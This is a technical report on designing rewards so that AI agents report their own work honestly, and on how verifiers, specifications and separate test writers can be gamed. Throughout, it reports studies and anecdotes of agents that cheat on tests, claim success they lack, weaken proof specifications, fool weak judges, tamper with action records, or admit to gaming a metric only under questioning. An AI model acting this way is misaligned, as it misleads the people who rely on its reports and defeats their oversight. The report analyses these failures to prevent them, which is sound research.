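An agent's report on its own work can be part of its reward if the reward is for accuracy and the agent does not decide what counts as accurate. Rewarding favourable reports teaches the agent to claim success.

Accurate reports matter because people often read them instead of the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents gave to real users and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A true statement can also mislead, as when an agent cheats to pass its tests and then reports that "all tests pass". In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models faced impossible coding tasks with a contradictory test. They cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in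 only 72 of those. Two Claude models never cheated on the same tasks and reported the contradiction in 238 of 240 attempts.

### Rewarding "done" and rewarding accuracy

Suppose an agent ends each task by reporting "done" or "not done". One developer gives a reward of 1 for every "done". Another checks the work independently and gives 1 whenever the report matches the result of the check. If the check is always right, the rewards are as follows.

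| What happened | Report | Reward for claiming completion | Reward for agreeing with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | "done" | 1 | 1 |
| Finished | "not done" | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished | "done" | 1 | 0 |
| Unfinished | "not done" | 0 | 1 |

With the first developer, the agent earns the most by reporting "done", whether or not it finished the work. Wang and Wu's agents, described in the first section, had a mild version of this incentive because they earned 0.1 for a positive progress report even if it was inaccurate. With the second developer, an honest report always earns more than a false one.

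A developer can accidentally reward claims if the judge gives credit for what the agent says it did. Yang and colleagues mention an assistant, trained with a method called SALMON, that added notes to its answers calling them helpful or perfect until its developers introduced a rule against it. They also mention a model trained to simulate computer tools, which learned to include assurances of success in its output. A judge scored that output higher, although it was no more accurate.

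### How reliable does the check have to be?

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 if its report matches the check's result and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that its work is unfinished, and the check wrongly approves such work with probability b, reporting "done" earns b on average and reporting "not done" earns 1 − b. The honest report earns more only if b is below 0.5.

An agent's own tests can fail this condition. In the *FEATUREARC* study described earlier, 70% of incorrect stages ended with a passing test run. If a developer used those runs to check the agent's report, a false "done" would earn 0.70 on average and an honest "not done" only 0.30.

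The requirement is stricter when the agent is unsure. Suppose the check approves 90% of finished work and 30% of unfinished work, and the agent estimates a 40% chance that it has finished. "Done" will agree with the check with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so it has a higher expected reward than "not done" even though the agent estimates that the work is probably unfinished. With these error rates, "done" has the higher expected reward whenever the agent's confidence is above one in three. With a perfect check, the threshold would be one in two.

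A report can also include a confidence level to show this kind of doubt. *SVR* (2026) trains a model to judge its own answer and state its confidence in that judgment, while a program compares the answer with the correct one.

The reward can't depend only on whether the agent's report matches a check of its work, because an agent could then earn full reward by doing nothing and saying so. The reward must also depend on success at the task, enough that an agent never earns more by failing and honestly reporting it than by succeeding.

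### What happens when the reward ignores the report

A developer could avoid all this by rewarding only the work, but then the model's honesty may vary by chance from one training run to another. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to admit failure on an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with a reward only for solving the puzzle, and repeated this training twenty times. Across the repeats, the final model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures.

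On average, the admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%. But results varied between training runs, and a developer who trains a model once gets only one of them. Even tiny rounding differences in the computation could change that result.

The reward also worked slightly against admissions of failure. These mostly occur in failed attempts, so the group method discourages them along with the wrong answers. When Feng and colleagues protected admissions from this effect in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average, but the protection did not reliably make the runs more alike.

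### Tasks that the developer knows are impossible

One easy way to check a report is to set an impossible task. OpenAI described this method in 2025 in the system card for GPT-5, its published account of the model's safety testing. OpenAI disabled tools, removed images that a question depended on, or set coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not overcome, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

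On tests of this kind, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers less often than the earlier model o3. The rates were 17% versus 47% on coding tasks, 11% versus 61% with broken browsing tools, and 9% versus 87% with missing images. In representative conversations, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of the GPT-5 model's responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. The two models differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

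The lesson may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and explain what they had covered. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. For three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after it began rewarding admissions, that figure was 93.6%.

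Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review hard, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this explanation. It would fit their results, since doing a tedious task takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

### A proof and the model's verdict on it

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) put a self-report directly into the reward. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes a mathematical proof in ordinary language, then an evaluation of the proof that lists any problems and ends with a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.

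The researchers trained this skill because, before the training, the model tended to mark a proof as correct when asked to write and assess it in one go, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_format checks that the answer has the required layout. R_Y, also written s, is the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the model gives itself. R_meta measures the quality of the written evaluation, including whether the problems it lists are real. If the layout is right and the written evaluation gets full marks, the total rewards are as follows.

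| Verifier's score | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the model earns the most when its self-evaluation matches the verifier's. It also gains nothing by failing on purpose, because a rigorous proof with a completely wrong self-evaluation earns 0.76, more than a slightly flawed proof with an accurate self-evaluation.

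The verifier is a language model trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored. At first it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws existed. After they added the meta-verifier's scores to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

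The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked its proofs. On problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. It used a lot of computation to get these results, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof.

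This is good evidence that a model can learn to assess its own proofs usefully. The self-evaluation reward's contribution is less clear, because Shao and colleagues report no version trained without it. They also told the model in its prompt that falsely claiming that a proof was correct was the worst possible answer, which may have helped by itself.

### A separate reward for confessing

The proof model receives one total reward for its proof and its self-evaluation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards an answer and the model's report on it separately. The model first answers a request, and the developer then asks for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score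 never affects the reward for the answer.

To see why the separation matters, suppose that a successful hack earns 1 for the answer, and that the judge always gives an honest confession 1 but gives a false denial 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. A model that hacks and confesses earns 2, and one that hacks and denies it earns 1.3 on average. If the developer cancelled the answer's reward after a confession, confessing would earn only 1, which is less than the 1.3 for denying.

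The drawback is that the model keeps the reward for the hack. An honest attempt that fails, followed by an accurate report, earns a reward of 1 in this example, so the model still gets more reward by hacking. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5's reasoning model this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it confessed to therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

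In the most informative experiment, a weak judge graded both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. Its answers got worse while their apparent accuracy improved. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of its failures.

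*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that even if the judge believes false denials half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. A confession points to the fault, which is easier to check than searching the whole answer for faults. A judge that can't count well can still recognise the trick when the model describes it.

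This argument is strongest for flagrant cheating. If a program has a subtle flaw, checking the statement "nothing is wrong" is as hard as checking the program. Suppose the judge believed 95% of such denials but accepted only 90% of honest confessions, because the flaw is hard to demonstrate. The model would then get more reward for denying the flaw than for confessing it. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to the model's confusion or to ambiguous instructions.

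In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly made the model more definite. After misbehaving, it more often said that it had broken a particular instruction, rather than that it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to score badly on purpose. It usually admitted giving wrong answers on that test but didn't explain why. The researchers also warn that a model may answer the confession's questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

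The same weights produce the answer and the confession, even when each has its own reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that honesty training could therefore affect the model's ordinary work. It puts honest reporting in an add-on that the developer switches off while the model does its main task.

### Feature lists, progress files and completion flags

Agents on long projects also keep written records of their progress, because an agent starts each new session with no memory of the last one. In the following examples, no score computed from these records is used to train the model.

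Anthropic described one such arrangement in November 2025. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, one agent turns a request such as "build a browser" into a list of features, a progress file and flags that record which features pass their tests. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) adds that the list had over 200 features, all marked as not passing at the start. The developers told the coding agent not to remove or edit the tests, but the instruction alone does not prevent this. If the agent wrongly marks a feature as passing, it has no reason to return to that feature in a later session.

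*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to predict properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The agent recorded its results and failed approaches in a progress file. An optional loop can send an agent back to work up to twenty times, until it declares the task "DONE". In this project, the agent could also compare its results with those of an established program, with a target accuracy of 0.1%. But for a while it tested only one set of physical values, so it could have met the target for those values and missed errors for others.

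In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of using separate agents to build and evaluate applications. Agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient. In early runs, it found real problems and then talked itself into approving the work. But it was much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the builder criticise itself. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed on criteria for finishing it, 27 of them in one stage, and the evaluator then checked these by using the running application.

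With this arrangement, the agents built a game-making program with a playable game, while the game in a single agent's version did not respond to the controls. The arrangement also cost over twenty times as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the evaluator.

*My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a developer's account, shows what can go wrong when the agent controls the measure of progress. The developer asked Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and told it that its "reward signal" was the share of tests that passed. Claude, which could add tests itself, reached 341 of 348, skipped the seven hardest failures and kept adding tests.

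The measure is flawed because adding easy tests can raise it as much as fixing a bug. Fixing one of the seven bugs would raise the share from 341/348 to 342/348, and adding 58 easy tests that pass would raise it to 399/406, which is the same fraction. The account is a single anecdote about a prompt, and no training took place. Claude first said that it wanted to cover more of the language and admitted to gaming the measure only after pointed questions, so its motive is uncertain.

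### What still depends on the checker

Rewarding a model for agreeing with a checker teaches it to predict the checker's verdict, which matches honest reporting only where the checker is right. Suppose the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 always overlooked a certain gap and gave full marks to a proof that contained it. A model that noticed the gap would earn at most 0.88 for reporting a minor flaw, but 1.00 for claiming the proof was complete.

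The verifier is also less independent than a human marker. Shao and colleagues started each new proof writer from the latest verifier, and started later verifiers from a model trained to both write and verify proofs. In the last two rounds, automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but didn't report a figure for the agreement. A blind spot shared by the writer and verifier could also persist.

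Using one model to both write answers and check them makes this worse because, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains, training can raise the reward by making the checking more permissive. Practice checking answers with known verdicts reduces the problem but does not remove it, so the system also penalises unwarranted approvals. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run that treated the model's most common answer as correct. The rewards' accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

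The outside check can work even if it covers only some of the problems. *Checking the Checkers* reviews another study in which correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

An agent's claims about its actions are easier to check than its claims about quality, because the system can record what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues used such records to determine which files an agent had opened, without having to judge the review itself. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record. It scored 93% on a measure that weights honest and dishonest reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find false claims. They did not train an agent against the detector. In the LeetCode experiments, most models trained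 against a language-model judge still learned to hack.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues recount that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents expected a grader to read their records and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked actions.

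## Does a machine-checked proof help if the agent also wrote the specification?

A machine-checked proof can rule out bugs that a set of tests would miss, but only if the specification forbids them. An agent that also writes the specification can get a proof accepted by requiring less of the code. Two systems, from 2024 and 2025, ran into this problem, and both needed a separate check on the specifications.

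### What the proof covers

A verifier checks code against a specification, which has a precondition defining the inputs the program must handle and a postcondition defining what must be true of the output. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, verified proof checker will reject it.

A machine-checked proof defeats the trick from the MONA experiment, since a function that returns one memorised answer can't satisfy a strict specification on every input. But the verifier doesn't check whether the specification is strict enough. The comparison below shows which of four postconditions each of three wrong sorting functions meets. A correct sort meets all four.

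| Postcondition | Always returns an empty list | Returns a zero for each number | Sorts, but drops repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in ascending order | meets it | meets it | meets it |
| Also has the same length as the input | fails | meets it | fails |
| Also contains the same numbers, ignoring repeats | fails | fails | meets it |
| Also contains each number the same number of times | fails | fails | fails |

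Only the last postcondition excludes all three.

A precondition can weaken a specification too. If it admits only lists that are already sorted, the do-nothing function meets even the last postcondition. In a subtler example from *VERINA* (2025), a set of verified programming tasks, a model wrote a precondition requiring a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list, which wrongly excluded the case where the two are equal.

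### Why even a perfect programmer would promise less

A correct program earns the same reward from a strict self-written test suite as from an easy one. But a verifier can fail to prove a correct program, so an agent can earn more by writing a weaker specification. Suppose an agent always writes a correct sort and earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. If it proves the full specification in 20% of attempts and one that requires only ascending order in 95%, it earns an average of 0.20 with the full specification and 0.95 with the weaker one.

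The reward is also all or nothing. A program that fails four tests in ten still gets 0.6 if the reward is the pass rate, but a single clause that the agent can't prove reduces the reward to zero. The easiest way for the agent to get the reward is then to delete that clause from the specification.

### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

Engineers met a version of this problem in model checking, in which a program explores every state a model of a system can reach. Suppose they check that whenever a train approaches a crossing, the barrier closes. If a mistake in the model means that no train ever approaches, the property holds whatever the barrier does, a result engineers call *vacuous*.

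One way to detect vacuity is to change part of the property and check it again. If "whenever a train approaches, the barrier opens" also holds, the barrier's behaviour did not affect the result. The same method catches some incorrect sorting functions. The function that returns an empty list and the one that returns zeros both still pass if "ascending" becomes "descending". The method misses the function that drops repeats, because that function fails the altered version, just as a correct sort does.

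A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic check that a program has at least one postcondition that refers to something defined in the specification. But the paper points out that the definition could be "true", in which case the program passes the check even though the proof is meaningless.

### AlphaVerus: translating existing specifications

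Few examples of verified code existed for Verus, a verifier for Rust with fewer than ten public projects. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used a 70-billion-parameter model to translate existing programs into Verus from Dafny, an older verified language, including each program's specification, code and proof. Accepted translations served as examples in the model's later prompts, while its weights stayed fixed. The model therefore wrote the Verus specifications, but each had a Dafny original to match.

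The researchers also ran the system on 100 programs without their filters. The model produced one translation containing "assume (false)", a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept a contradiction as true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so any program passes. Once that translation was among the examples, the model used the statement more and more, until it appeared in all its programs. When the researchers blocked it, the model switched to trivial specifications and rarer debugging statements, including one that allows infinite loops. So the problem can grow without any reward or change of weights, because the system copies whatever passed.

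The full system bans known loopholes and has a model compare each translation with its source. It also tests each specification by asking the model for the simplest program that would satisfy it, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of 32 attempts passes, the system discards the translation. It collected 579 of these exploits and kept 247 translations, though several exploits may target the same specification.

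With the surviving programs as examples, the model produced verified solutions for 27.1% of 85 test functions, up from 11.8% with a basic prompt. Letting it repair failed attempts raised this to 32.9%. People had written the specifications for this test, so the model could not improve its score by weakening them.

The attack catches specifications that a trivial program can satisfy, but it would miss a postcondition that ignores repeats unless the attacker thought to try a program that drops them.

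### Re:Form: rewarding specifications that pass

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Dafny specifications for given programs, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already written reference specifications. The models first learned by imitating examples. Some then earned rewards for valid syntax and for specifications that the verifier could prove. Others earned those rewards plus another if their specification was at least as strong as the reference.

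| Training | Accepted by verifier, 0.5B model | At least as strong as reference, 0.5B model | Accepted by verifier, 14B model | At least as strong as reference, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for acceptance | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for acceptance and strength | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance alone raised the larger model's acceptance rate by 30 percentage points but its share of strong specifications by only 3. If all the strong specifications were accepted, this training reduced the percentage of accepted specifications that were strong from 54% to 40% for the larger model and from 54% to 22% for the smaller one. The models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add trivial ones, such as "500 is at most 5,000" or a condition followed by "or true".

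This is the clearest evidence that rewarding a model for passing a verifier weakens the specifications it writes. The code came from elsewhere, so the model could not have written weak specifications to excuse its own bad code. It wrote them because they were easier to prove.

The strength reward also uses the verifier, which has to prove two things:

- Every input that the reference permits is also permitted by the new precondition.
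- For those inputs, any output that meets the new postcondition also meets the reference postcondition.

Suppose the reference for a sorting function requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input. A specification that requires only ascending order would fail. If the reference required only ascending order, a specification that required both would still pass.

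But the method inherits any gap in the reference. If the reference were only "ascending order", a model would get the full reward for strength by repeating it. Claude wrote the references, and the verifier had confirmed only that they were true of the code, not that they were complete.

Conditional clauses can also hide gaps in a specification. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks for a princess in a grid. The reference specification assumes that there is one and requires the returned position to contain her. The model trained for strength wrote one clause requiring that the grid have no princess if both returned coordinates are −1, and another requiring that the position contain her if neither is −1. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference. But a program that always returned row −1 and column 3 would satisfy both clauses as printed, because neither applies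 to that answer.

### Propose, Solve, Verify: one model sets the specification for another

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses specifications as tasks for self-play. A proposer writes them at a requested difficulty, and a 3-billion-parameter solver writes code and proofs to meet them. Training uses only solutions that Verus accepts. The researchers steer the proposer with examples in its prompt, so it isn't rewarded when the solver succeeds. The solver can't edit the specification.

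The system removes duplicate and badly formed specifications but does not filter out trivial ones. Even so, the solver solved 25.3% of problems on one benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 11.0% when it trained without the proposed specifications. It solved only 11.3% when it trained on every solution, including those Verus rejected.

Trivial specifications probably did little harm because the solver only had to meet the specification it was given. If a task asks only for a list in ascending order, an empty list is a correct answer. Such an example teaches the solver little, but it isn't an error. Similarly, a badly written program still makes a valid question when Python supplies the answer. The system also keeps at most one solution per specification and asks for equal numbers of tasks at four difficulty levels, which limits how many easy examples enter training.

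The paper calls its training signal "non-exploitable", but an appendix explains that verification is reliable only with respect to the specification. A specification can easily be incomplete, as the paper's own illustration shows. Its caption describes a sorting function with the guarantee that the output is sorted, but a function that always returns an empty list would also meet that guarantee.

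None of these three systems trained a policy to write a specification and then rewarded the same policy for code that met it. AlphaVerus started from source programs, Re:Form started from fixed code, and the proposer in Propose, Solve, Verify earned no reward. Proofs still lack a direct counterpart to the MONA coding experiment.

### How to check a specification

Developers can test a specification by running it on examples of right and wrong outputs. As with a test suite, this measures how well it accepts what is right and rejects what is wrong, and mutation can supply the wrong programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) checks specifications this way, without needing an expert's version to compare them with. It found model-written specifications that left out facts about the input, rejected correct outputs or accepted wrong ones. One specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when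 the task required pairs without one. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), this kind of check found errors that language-model judges had missed.

Training can also help. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) describes models that write conditions to check at points inside a program. After training on verified examples, the share of non-trivial conditions rose from 39.3% to 83.4%, though a non-trivial condition can still miss bugs.

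If a trusted version of the specification exists, the developer can compare the agent's version with it, but most software has no trusted version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean. A comparison program then confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean. Without this check, the agents could have proved an easier statement with the same name.

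That leaves human review. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. Specification quality matters for current models. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), replacing the models' specifications with human-written ones raised scores by 5.08 percentage points on average, while using a stronger model for the proofs added 3.05.

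Careful human work takes a lot of time, though. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. Reading a finished specification should take less time than writing one, but experts also make mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026), one side in a public dispute over a verified cryptography library, alleges that the library's specification had contained an error since its first version in August 2024. It adds that the developers had told the verifier to accept the relevant proof without checking it, so verification didn't expose the mismatch between the specification and the code.

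### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code, the machine instructions that actually run. One kind of proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library and compiled for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

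This is much stronger than a passing test run because the proof covers every possible input. If the limit were only eight bytes, there would be about 18 billion billion inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take over 580,000 years.

But that result doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or uses of the library that the test program never tries. A test program that called only one harmless function would give a valid proof but almost no information about the rest of the library. The proof also doesn't show that the library does its job. A sorting library that always returned an empty list could be free of memory errors, and so could a library that had lost a feature in a supposed bug fix.

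The choice of which property to prove seems to have come mostly from people. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source programs large numbers of generated inputs to make them crash. Anthropic describes the method as turning tests into proofs. This suggests that Claude started from existing test programs and the general goal of proving the absence of memory errors, rather than inventing a separate standard for each library.

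A general property, such as the absence of memory errors, is much harder for an agent to weaken unnoticed. A reviewer can examine one definition of a memory error and apply it to all 123 libraries, whereas proving that each library does what its users want would take 123 different specifications. The reviewer would still have to check the input limits and the test programs, because an agent could narrow the claim there.

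The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime, so a better specification of the compression code would not have exposed the error.

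## Does it help if someone else writes the tests?

Having someone else write the tests can remove an agent's incentive to make them easy, but it doesn't make the tests correct. In the most direct comparison so far, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved by only a third of a percentage point more with a separate test writer than when one model wrote both the code and the tests. Separate authors, whether people or language models, also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

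### Five possible authors

A developer can hide the code from the model while it writes the tests, or give the job to a frozen copy of the model, a second model the developer trains, another developer's model or a person.

| Author of the tests | Could training make the tests easier? | Would the author misread the task in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without seeing its code | Yes, if the tests get credit for the code's reward | Very likely |
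| A frozen copy of the model | No | Very likely |
| A second model, trained separately | Depends on its own reward | Likely, especially if both started as the same model |
| Another developer's model | Not unless someone trains it too | Somewhat less likely |
| A person | No | Less likely, but people and models find some of the same things hard |

The last column is a judgement based on the studies of shared errors described below.

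Hiding the code from the test writer may not be enough. *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that a description generated from buggy code still depends on that code, even if the test writer sees only the description. For example, if a model's sorting function wrongly drops duplicates, the model might summarise it as "returns each number once, in order". Someone else who writes tests from that summary will require the function to drop duplicates.

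A frozen copy of the agent can't learn to write easier tests, but the agent can learn to sway a frozen model that reads its work, as happened with the loan summaries in the MONA experiments. The copy is safer if it writes the tests before the agent has produced anything.

### Code-A1: opposed rewards for coder and tester

*Code-A1*, published by researchers at Zhejiang University in March 2026, trains two copies of the same model, a coder that writes programs and a tester that writes tests. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when those programs fail.

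For each problem, the coder writes eight programs. The tester reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests aimed at its weaknesses. The system then runs every test on a reference solution, discards tests that crash or repeat another test, and replaces any wrong expected output with the reference solution's output.

The system also keeps a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs failed. Each stored test has a count that rises by one when a program fails the test and falls by one when a program passes it. The system removes the test when its count reaches zero. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones, so a program that brings back an old bug loses reward even if the new tests are easy.

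The tester's reward is

R = αV + (1 − α)D

D = (H − P + 1) / 2

V is the share of its tests that were valid before any correction. D measures difficulty using the program's pass rates on the stored tests (H) and the new tests (P). If the problem has no stored tests, D is 1 − P. The weight α sets the balance between validity and difficulty.

Suppose a sorting function passes 60% of the stored tests. The table compares three suites of five tests that the tester could write for it.

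| Suite | V | P | D | R if α = 0 | R if α = 0.5 | R if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lists that are already sorted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Varied lists, with one wrong expected output | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Very hard lists, with four wrong expected outputs | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Only the middle setting favours the useful suite. Experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed this pattern. With α at 1, the tester drifted towards writing trivial tests. With α at 0, it produced hard tests by chance instead of learning to write them, and training became unstable. The overall measure, the tester's accuracy multiplied by its mutation score, was 3.94 with α at 0 and 7.14 with α at 0.5.

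At α = 1, the tester drifted toward trivial tests even though it was a separate model that gained nothing from the coder's success. It wrote them because they were the easiest to get right. Using a separate model therefore doesn't prevent weak tests unless the tester is also rewarded for writing difficult ones.

One problem asks for every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without repeating a set. The coder's program passed all the tests supplied with the problem but could return the same set more than once. After training, the tester wrote tests such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, which exposed the bug.

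### A gap of a third of a point

The researchers compared this arrangement with two others. In one, the coder trained on the fixed tests that came with the problems. In the other, a single model wrote both the code and the tests, but saw only the problem description when writing tests. The scores are averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Supplied tests | One model in both roles | Separate coder and tester |
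|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Separate models did best at every size, which is some evidence that the advantage is real. But at 7 billion parameters they led a single model by only 0.33 points, and *Code-A1* gives no margins of error. That lead is smaller than the 0.61-point difference between two training runs of the same system in Nunez and Najafirad's experiments. The single model also achieved 86% of the separate models' improvement, without a second model to train.

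The gap is probably small because every arrangement had trustworthy expected outputs. The single model's tests went through the same validation against the reference solution, so misreadings could not put wrong answers into the reward. Who writes the tests might matter much more without a reference solution, but the experiment can't show how much.

The near-tie between 70.37 and 70.39 also doesn't show that a model can replace a human test writer, because a model may have written many of the supplied tests. *Code-A1* calls these tests human-annotated, but its problems come from KodCode-V1, a collection whose title describes it as synthetic.

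The 1.5-billion-parameter results suggest that letting the tester see the code mattered more than making the tester a separate model. With a separate tester that could see the code, the coder averaged 56.95. The average fell to 55.00 when the researchers hid the code from the tester, and it was 55.88 when one model wrote both the code and the tests. Training on a fixed set of tests from an untrained copy of the model gave 55.40. The last three scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

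### Would a model collude with itself?

*Code-A1* argues that writing code and writing tests require separate models, because a single model that could see its own code would collude with itself by writing trivial tests to collect easy rewards. The paper's experiment doesn't test this claim, since its single model never saw its code while writing tests.

By the argument earlier in this report, it should depend on how training assigns credit. Suppose one model plays both roles and there are no stored tests. The coding step earns P and the testing step earns αV + (1 − α)(1 − P). If a developer adds these rewards and credits the total to both steps, the model earns

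P + αV + (1 − α)(1 − P) = (1 − α) + αV + αP

This total rises with the pass rate P, so easier tests increase it. The tester's own reward penalises easy tests, but the reward for passing code outweighs that penalty, as *Code-A1* claims. With α at 0.5, raising the pass rate from 40% to 100% adds 0.3 to the total.

However, *Code-A1*'s training compares each test suite only with other suites written for the same program. If a single model were trained this way, with only the tester's reward applied to its test-writing step, easy tests would score lower than harder ones. The model might then be able to read its own code and still write demanding tests for it. The researchers didn't try this, though it would take little extra work, since they already had both the single-model system and the tester's reward.

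Even when the tester is a separate model, a coder could also get easy tests by writing code or comments that lead the tester to overlook a bug. If the tester's reward is opposed to the coder's, training would push it to ignore such comments, but a frozen tester can't adapt.

### UTRL: a tester that never sees the code

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a system that also uses opposed rewards. Its tester writes tests from the problem description alone. The tester and coder start as copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model and take turns training on 15,249 contest problems with reference solutions.

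The tester's main reward, weighted at 85%, is the share of eight programs from the coder that fail at least one valid test. The other 15% is for validity, which is the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by 12 if the tester wrote fewer than 12.

When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum of 12 tests, the tester shrank its suites to two or three basic tests copied from the problem statement. Two such tests earn full marks for validity without the minimum, but only 2/12, or 0.17, with it. When they instead removed the validity reward, more than half of the tests were invalid.

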